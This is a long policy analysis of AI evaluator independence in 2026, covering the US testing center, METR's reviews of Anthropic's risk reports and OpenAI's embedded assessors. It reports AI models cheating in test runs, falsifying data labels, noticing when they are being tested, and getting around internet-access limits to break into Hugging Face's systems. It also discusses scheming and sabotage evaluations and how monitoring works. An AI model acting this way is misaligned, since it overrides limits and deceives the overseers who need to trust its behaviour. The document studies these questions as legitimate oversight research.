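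A company partly owned by one developer has therefore written a test that the government may apply to all of them. The first results give no sign that Scale made the test lenient, though. Scale ran about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered a question even after recognizing that it could be dangerous. A government with more testers of its own could write such questions itself, or at least check them against a second set.

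### Directors who came and went

The center has not had a permanent director since July 2026.

| Leader | Background | Time in charge | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left the government and later joined Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | Researcher at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Four days in April 2026 | The White House pushed him out |
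| Chris Fall | Head of the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term | April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman | Engineering dean at Purdue University, then director of NIST | Acting since July 2026 | Still in charge in November |

Burns started on a Monday and was pushed out by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that officials were concerned he had worked at Anthropic, which had fought bitterly with the administration. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in another direction.

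The officials reportedly objected to only one company, with which they were quarreling. Keeping developers' former employees out of the top job could be a sensible protection against capture, but a rule with that purpose would cover every developer. It would also have raised questions about Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and kept his post.

Fall came from government science rather than from a developer, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). When he left, a Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department had not named one by early November.

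### The halt to public reports

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

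The order to stop came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, such as how to defeat a safeguard, but a weaker reason to withhold every conclusion. The UK institute, for example, published its findings on the first Mythos model.

Members of both parties objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House in June to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible." Budd (2026) argued that through its reports the center helped researchers and had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In August the Democratic representative Ro Khanna complained that the center no longer published results on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. Khanna (2026) pointed out that Trump's AI Action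 Plan had directed the center to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate."

The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, which is slightly too broad. In July the center and the UK institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards had failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The center has also continued to publish advice:

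- In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, together with two security agencies. One practice in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is to share information publicly.
- In November it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives its user. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) set a deadline of February 22.

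So the public can still learn how the center thinks companies should test their models and respond to accidents, but it can no longer expect the center to report what it found when it tested a particular American model.

### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

The executive order behind the pause, signed on June 2, created a separate process for measuring how well AI models can hack. It works in four steps:

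1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified set of tests.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
3. The government asks the developer of such a model for access, for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to selected "trusted partners."
4. The director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

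All of this is voluntary. Gizmodo noted that the period was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft, rather than 30. The shorter period made the process easier for developers, but Gizmodo's report does not show that they caused the change.

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework for these tests. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or the start date for companies, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide who meets it, with no outside check. It also found no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

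Suppose a model counts as covered if it completes at least 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 70 percent. An official who wanted to spare its developer the wait could raise the threshold to 80 percent, and one who wanted to delay a company out of favor could lower it. Because the threshold and the score are both secret, Congress and competitors would see only that one company had to wait and another did not.

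Some of the complaints came from within the industry. Nolan (2026) quoted a critic who called the framework a "de facto licensing regime," and reported warnings that Washington might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. If established developers had sought secrecy to hold back smaller ones, this would resemble the capture Stigler described, in which firms use the state against their rivals. Established developers have a motive to do this, but so far there is no evidence that they did.

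### The White House Accord

On September 29, after several alarming incidents with AI agents, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement known as the White House Accord. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

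The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. The text said "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee it. By November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises.

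"They're going to be policing each other," Trump said, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Nuclear utilities oversee one another in a similar way through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but the AI accord lacks two of the conditions that Rees thought the institute's success depended on. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and the accord has no regulator behind it that could shut a company down if peer pressure failed.

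### Industry influence or political control?

On the six conditions, the center looks much like the UK institute.

| Condition | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access and data | Present | Developers supply models by agreement and can withhold them |
| Staff | Partly present | Its first director joined Anthropic and its head of safety came from OpenAI, but later directors came from government and academia |
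| Expertise | Partly present | Able staff, but few of them, and a test that Scale built |
| Home | Present | Commerce promotes AI exports and calls the center industry's point of contact |
| Cooperation | Present | No federal law makes developers take part |
| Worldview | Partly present | A promotional department, alongside safety researchers and real conflict with Anthropic |

The last grade rests on thin evidence, because outsiders can no longer read the reports in which the center might disagree with a developer.

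Exposure to industry does not mean that industry caused the events of 2026. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please technology companies, but nobody has reported an altered finding. There is better evidence of industry-friendly pressure within the White House. Transformer reported that Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser there, pushed for terms that suited the companies during the dispute over Anthropic's models.

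The halt to publication meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The administration valued public reports in its own AI plan, so stopping them arguably moved policy away from the public interest, although the plan's words "as appropriate" left officials some discretion. The test also requires intent by the industry, which is missing. American developers may be glad to avoid embarrassing reports, but they had no obvious reason to want reports of propaganda in Chinese models withheld, since those models compete with theirs.

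Political control explains more of the record. White House officials removed Burns, stopped the reports and asked developers to give American agencies new models before the British institute saw them. They appear to have been pursuing their own quarrel, at least in Burns's case. Their treatment of the center resembles the recent pressure on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the center has no founding statute to protect it.

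Rivalry among agencies may explain some of the rest. The Wall Street Journal described the June order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group work that the center was already doing. An official who wants his own agency to run the tests can sideline another agency without helping any company.

Political control can still give industry a way to gain influence. If the White House decides which findings the public sees, a developer can appeal to the president's advisers and has little need to win over the center's scientists. During the export ban, Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access to its models. Anthropic may have deserved that outcome, but the officials who decided the matter had not tested the model.

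OpenAI's position further complicates the case for industry capture. OpenAI called for a stronger center about a week before news of the halt, and by August it had asked policymakers for more money and support. It therefore probably did not want the center weakened, at least as a testing body. These requests are much weaker evidence that it wanted the center to be independent. A company can benefit from a respected government tester whose approval reassures customers, or prefer one voluntary federal program to many state laws. Olney's advice to the railroads about weak supervisors may also apply here. OpenAI's support would be stronger evidence of good faith if OpenAI also supported letting the center publish findings that a developer disliked.

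### Closer to the White House

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

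Some people welcome this because they think it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. The events of the summer support that argument, since the center had tested Anthropic's model and still had little say. In Britain, the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and the institute has more influence across government than the American center does.

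But the British institute also has a large budget and publishes critical findings, so its standing does not depend only on whom its staff can reach. By November, the American center had gained neither a bigger regular budget nor permission to resume its reports. Influence that depends on a patron can also end when the patron leaves. On November 20, Combs (2026) reported in *Trump didn't think fired US cyber director Sean Cairncross was 'good enough'* that Trump had fired one of the two men the center's officials were supposed to report to.

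## METR and its reviews of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims. It isn't part of any government, so it doesn't face the political control that has silenced the American testing center. But it sees a developer's confidential evidence only with the developer's permission, and some of its staff are friends with people whose work it judges. METR is therefore the best case for testing whether the cultural capture Kwak described in banking also occurs in AI.

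### A nonprofit that accepts tokens but not money

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded before he joined the US government's testing center. METR became independent in December 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and is best known for measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans.

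METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

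Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, a unit of text, and they give METR free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. By Adan and colleagues' standard, METR controls this resource only partly. METR could now afford to buy some of what it needs, but no purchase would replace access to unreleased models or internal documents.

Some of METR's staff came from developers. Tom Cunningham was an economist at OpenAI, and Joe Benton did safety research at Anthropic. Others, such as Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, came from the philanthropies that fund much AI safety research. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, so its researchers have less reason than most nonprofit staff to seek higher pay at a developer. They still give up any shares a developer would offer.

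### How METR reviews a risk report

In a risk report, a developer argues that the danger from its models is low. The report resembles the safety case a nuclear operator submits, except that it doesn't need a regulator's approval. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first risk report in October 2025, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026. It dealt with sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on how the two organizations worked:

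1. On February 11, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft and showed which passages it planned to withhold.
2. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points in a shared chat channel and in comments on the draft. It also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review.
3. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its own review on February 25.
4. Anthropic revised the risk report and returned it on March 3.
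5. METR updated its review to match the revised report. On March 4 it sent both versions to Anthropic for a check before publication.

METR published its review on March 12. Anthropic could veto the whole review or remove sensitive information from it, and METR could disclose any removals. Anthropic used only the power to remove information, and METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model. A veto would have been awkward for the company, since it had let METR say publicly that a review was underway.

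METR graded each of Anthropic's main claims on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed. It calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty but does not change the report's main conclusion, and "critical" if it is serious enough to make METR reject that conclusion. METR found no critical issues.

### The sabotage review

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible," but had two large objections to Anthropic's argument. First, Anthropic had relied on staged tests to show that the model had no dangerous goals, without properly studying whether the model recognized them as tests. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of what the model was unable to do, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

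METR was also uncertain about one of the four claims Anthropic's case rested on, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions from its testers. METR had reason for doubt from its own tests, where it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked both models in the same way.

Much of what METR learned came from Anthropic's private answers, and METR dropped three criticisms because of them. In another case, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for anything that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR relied on Anthropic's description of that check when it downgraded its criticism from significant to minor.

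METR did question reassuring evidence in at least one case, though. Anthropic also told it that an experiment on whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed had flaws and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

METR was less critical of what Anthropic withheld from the public report. Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought all five decisions were reasonable, though it believed Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

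### The survey of 16 employees

The survey came up again in METR's next review, published on May 8, which covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. The concern is that models could take over scientific work and greatly speed up the development of dangerous technology, including better AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace even its entry-level researchers, so the risk was very low. METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

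Anthropic had asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. It reported that none of them thought so. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several problems with that result:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50 percent.
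- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and one heading asked about abilities "we don't expect to see."
- Five people had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and not with the others.

The first problem alone makes the survey nearly useless for showing that a risk is very low. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would all have chosen the lowest answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 percent.

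Anthropic also miscounted the follow-up answers. It had counted one of the five people as a no, but later told METR that this person had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 answers below 50 percent and one missing. METR had missed the error in March, when it wrote in its sabotage review that all five had changed their answers to no. It had trusted Anthropic's account of its own survey and found the error only after further correspondence. Even then, it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

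METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the public having used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. METR wrote that without such outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have classed some issues as critical.

### Why METR publishes two versions

When a developer corrects its report after seeing METR's draft review, METR publishes two reviews. The first covers the report as METR originally received it, and is the one METR recommends to readers. The second is an updated review with a list of the criticisms METR has removed. METR does this because keeping the old criticisms would be unfair to the developer, but removing them would make the original report look better than it was.

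After Anthropic revised the sabotage report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had not specified which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. In May, METR removed two issues, including the one about the miscounted answer, because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It promised another update if the public version differed in a way that mattered.

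These lists help outsiders judge whether METR softened a finding because it had learned something new or because it had given in. They are incomplete because METR discussed its first drafts with Anthropic before finishing the "original" reviews. METR marked the points it dropped from the sabotage review after private correspondence, but readers cannot see most of the information that persuaded METR to drop them.

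### The move inside

In a September 2026 essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier," Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators, "such as METR," ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to do this whether or not its competitors did.

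Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors' closeness to bankers worried Kwak. METR also lacks the legal authority that bank supervisors have, and depends on what Anthropic agrees to.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. But Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given up its veto over publication. METR had been asking for that change since at least March.

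| Question | METR's reviews, spring 2026 | METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free tokens | The same, with equipment and workspace from Anthropic |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Either side | Either side |
| Who controls publication? | Anthropic could redact or veto | METR decides whether to publish; Anthropic can redact, and METR can disclose that it did |

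Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, and with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Anthropic said in its announcement that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture is a very different evaluator from METR. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will try to break Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to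 use Claude.

Accenture has some independence because it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner. But it profits when its clients trust Claude, so a damaging finding could hurt its sales. Among the six conditions, it has the problem of housing the evaluator in an organization that promotes the industry, which METR mostly avoids. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

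### What METR could publish from inside

METR published its first major findings under the new terms on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

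Readers can check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

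In the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review but changed only the wording of one minor point. It had no veto in the autumn, but it removed most of the best evidence from the review. The new terms are still better because METR can now always publish a verdict. But the deeper an evaluator looks into a company, the more of its findings will be trade secrets, so better access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence.

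A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. On December 4 the company refused to give the committee either the full report or the missing information. In Anthropic's reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." After Fukushima, Japan's Diet commission used legal powers to find its most damaging evidence about blackouts. Nobody has yet used such powers to check METR's account of Anthropic.

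A second document from November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is better evidence of METR's independence. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

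Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed that difference. The correction did not suit Anthropic, whose public wording had sounded more reassuring than its private view. The finding that its models were improving twice as fast is harder to interpret, because investors might have welcomed that finding and Amodei was already warning about rapid progress.

### Friends, offices and grants

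In September, before Boero reported METR's arrival at Anthropic, SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argued that METR could not stay independent there. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies." METR also worked at Constellation, a shared research center that hosted some developers' staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside, and that METR's evaluators would be spending their days with their friends or their boss's friends.

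In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, raised the same concern, citing evaluators' and developers' social ties and similar schools of thought. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also found widespread doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Disclosure lets readers discount a verdict, but it doesn't remove the bias. If Kwak is right, people may not notice this kind of bias in themselves, so they may not know what to disclose.

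The reviews offer some evidence that METR's staff are probably willing to embarrass their friends at Anthropic. METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning in both spring reviews, exposed the miscounted answer while Anthropic could still veto publication, and corrected the company's public wording in November. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR published.

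However, METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk in each of these reviews. Anthropic may have been right each time, but this means nobody has seen METR tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous, which is when friendship would matter most. Cultural capture might also show up in smaller ways, such as METR's readiness to accept private explanations or its approval of all five redactions in March. Neither choice was unreasonable, but a less friendly reviewer might have asked for the documents.

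Gyges's other charges vary in strength.

METR had about 35 employees and Anthropic had thousands, so Gyges doubted that METR could even record what Anthropic was doing. METR now lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders, more than the essay implies. These staff can investigate a few questions well, as the November reports show, but they can't monitor all of Anthropic.

Gyges traced $10 million of METR's funding to a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving had funded the program, and Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges conceded that he could not prove anyone had meant the grant to reach METR. In any case, METR has many other donors and could do without the money. The free tokens tie METR to Anthropic more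 directly than the grant does.

Gyges wrote that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice," whereas no bank can opt out of its regulator. This is the most serious charge, and METR cannot address it through its own policies. So far METR has acted as if it had little fear of losing access, and Anthropic gave it more access after the critical review in May. But Anthropic might respond differently to a finding that threatened an important release.

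Gyges also accused METR of complicity in Amodei's comparison with bank regulators because it had not corrected him. This is unfair, because METR's staff had earlier tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversees the developers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published nine days after the essay, Cotra (2026) warned against talk of "auditing" and "verifying" when the science of loss-of-control risk was so undeveloped. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

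Her argument is also a problem for METR. She thought the field could not develop safety standards if it had to rely on "opaque judgment." Six weeks later, METR published an assessment that outsiders largely have to accept on METR's judgment.

### The charge of bias toward alarm

Other critics think evaluators exaggerate the danger, and point to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of its members consider AI a leading threat to humanity. In 2024, some staff at America's standards institute reportedly threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Christiano, fearing his ties to the movement would damage the testing center's objectivity. METR grew out of his organization, and its stated mission includes the warning that humanity could lose control of AI.

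METR's verdicts don't fit this charge well. In May it found that Anthropic had not made its case, and an evaluator determined to raise the alarm could have stopped there. METR went on to conclude from other evidence that the risk was very low. In November it published an alternative calculation, based on models from all developers, that put the acceleration at 1.4 times the old rate instead of 1.9.

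The shared worldview matters more in the choice of questions. Anthropic and METR can disagree sharply about a survey and still both think catastrophe is the subject worth reviewing. METR noted that Anthropic's sabotage report did not try to cover AI's other possible harms, and it reviewed the report within those limits. METR also said it lacked the expertise to judge automation in fields such as cybersecurity. Someone worried mainly about fraud, surveillance or lost jobs would have learned almost nothing from these reviews.

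This also explains how Gyges and the critics of effective altruism can both be partly right. Many people at Anthropic share METR's fear of losing control of AI. An evaluator with the same fear may harshly criticize a weak safety argument and still trust the people who wrote it, believing that they share the evaluator's goals.

| Condition | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access and data | Present | Anthropic decides what METR sees and can redact what it publishes |
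| Staff | Partly present | Some staff came from developers; others came from charities and research |
| Expertise | Partly present | It runs its own tests and finds errors, but relies on Anthropic's accounts of internal work |
| Home | Absent | It has no parent body and refuses donations from developers and their employees |
| Cooperation | Present | Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement |
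| Worldview | Partly present | Strong social ties and shared fears, alongside published disagreement |

### Who has to prove what

Under an approval regime, the operator has to prove that its plant is safe. On one view, AI evaluation shifts this burden of proof from the company to the public. A developer can often release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, and that job falls to a few evaluators with limited time and access. If they find nothing, the developer can cite their work as reassurance.

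Risk reports partly reverse this, because the developer has to make the argument and METR judges whether it succeeds. But when METR found in its May review that Anthropic had failed to support its conclusion, the only consequences were a published criticism and some expected corrections. A nuclear regulator could have sent the application back.

METR also filled the gap in Anthropic's argument with evidence from after the model's release. In March it wrote that it would have been less confident in its assessment of sabotage risk if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. It was sensible for METR to use this evidence to estimate the risk, but such evidence can't justify the decision to release a model, because it doesn't exist until afterward. If Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, the evidence would have come from incidents during public use.

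Putting the whole burden of proof on developers also has a drawback. Cotra pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A regulator that demanded proof of safety might therefore have to stop every advanced model, including the safe ones. While neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on which side is required to, and at present developers can go ahead without proof.

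## OpenAI's agreements with four embedded assessors

In November 2026, a month after METR's staff began working inside Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to host four outside organizations as "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo and Transluce have published many of their terms, which show how much control OpenAI kept.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

Evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model from outside, shortly before its release. Such tests can reveal little, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples, Astra mentioned that it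 might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further reasons to start earlier. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by trying to corrupt the model that will replace it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can check those procedures by sending the model questions.

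These arguments became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Apollo argued that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar commitment.

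### What each assessor may see

OpenAI named the four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. Much of the detail is in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI and the assessors at length. The access includes checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and chains of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons.

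| Assessor | Time and people | Subject | What it may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months; six people | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | At first, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and some researchers |
| METR | Two assessments planned, the first limited to one training run | Misaligned behavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed; later, OpenAI's monitoring | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
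| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behavior | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | A team that studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals |

Apollo has the most clearly structured task, which is to assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that tough tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is specific enough that Apollo could find it false.

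METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. METR's agreement to do a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still preliminary in November.

### The common rules

OpenAI set rules for all four assessors on scope, on-site work, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication.

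An assessor and OpenAI first agree on a scope, meaning the questions and the material the assessor needs to answer them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

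Apollo and OpenAI were already disputing the scope of Apollo's work by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Part of the disagreement may be about timing, because OpenAI had described access for only the first of two stages. But if Meinke's description holds for the whole pilot, Apollo could hardly assess the claim about internal use.

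The assessors work at OpenAI's offices. On-site work lets a company share sensitive material under tighter physical security, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts among the main benefits of embedding. OpenAI gives Transluce's staff devices, workspace and computing power. But it must also approve each staff member beforehand, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The approval requirement gives OpenAI some say over who assesses it.

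If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact there. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. No one outside OpenAI's organization settles the dispute, but the committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so it can see what OpenAI removed from the public version.

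The rules on conflicts of interest include disclosure and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before changing jobs. A cooling-off period can discourage an assessor from softening a report in the hope of a job at OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends cooling-off periods for a different reason, to protect the developer's trade secrets. A rule designed for that purpose might keep an assessor from joining a competitor but still let OpenAI hire them, in which case it wouldn't help against capture.

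*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced seven principles for outside assessors in September, one of which gives OpenAI time to fix what an assessor has found before the assessor publishes. The delay is reasonable for a security flaw but harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI's tests are weak or its claims overstated, because readers can't misuse that information.

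### When an employee reveals something damaging

Under the most unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish information based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells an Apollo assessor that a model did badly on a deception test and that the team then left the test out of its safety case. This example is invented, but the published terms show roughly what would happen next.

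1. If OpenAI has not already approved the researcher as a contact, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.
2. After the conversation, Apollo can look for the test in the results it is allowed to see. If it finds the test there, it doesn't need an attestation.
3. If it can't find the test, it can ask OpenAI to attest to what the researcher said.
4. If OpenAI does so, Apollo can include the information in its report, though OpenAI may still ask for redactions of confidential details.
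5. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish what the researcher said. It can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

In the last case, Apollo might write that it could not fully assess the claim about tests because OpenAI declined to attest to relevant information from an employee. Readers would learn that information was missing and roughly what it concerned, but not that a model had failed a test.

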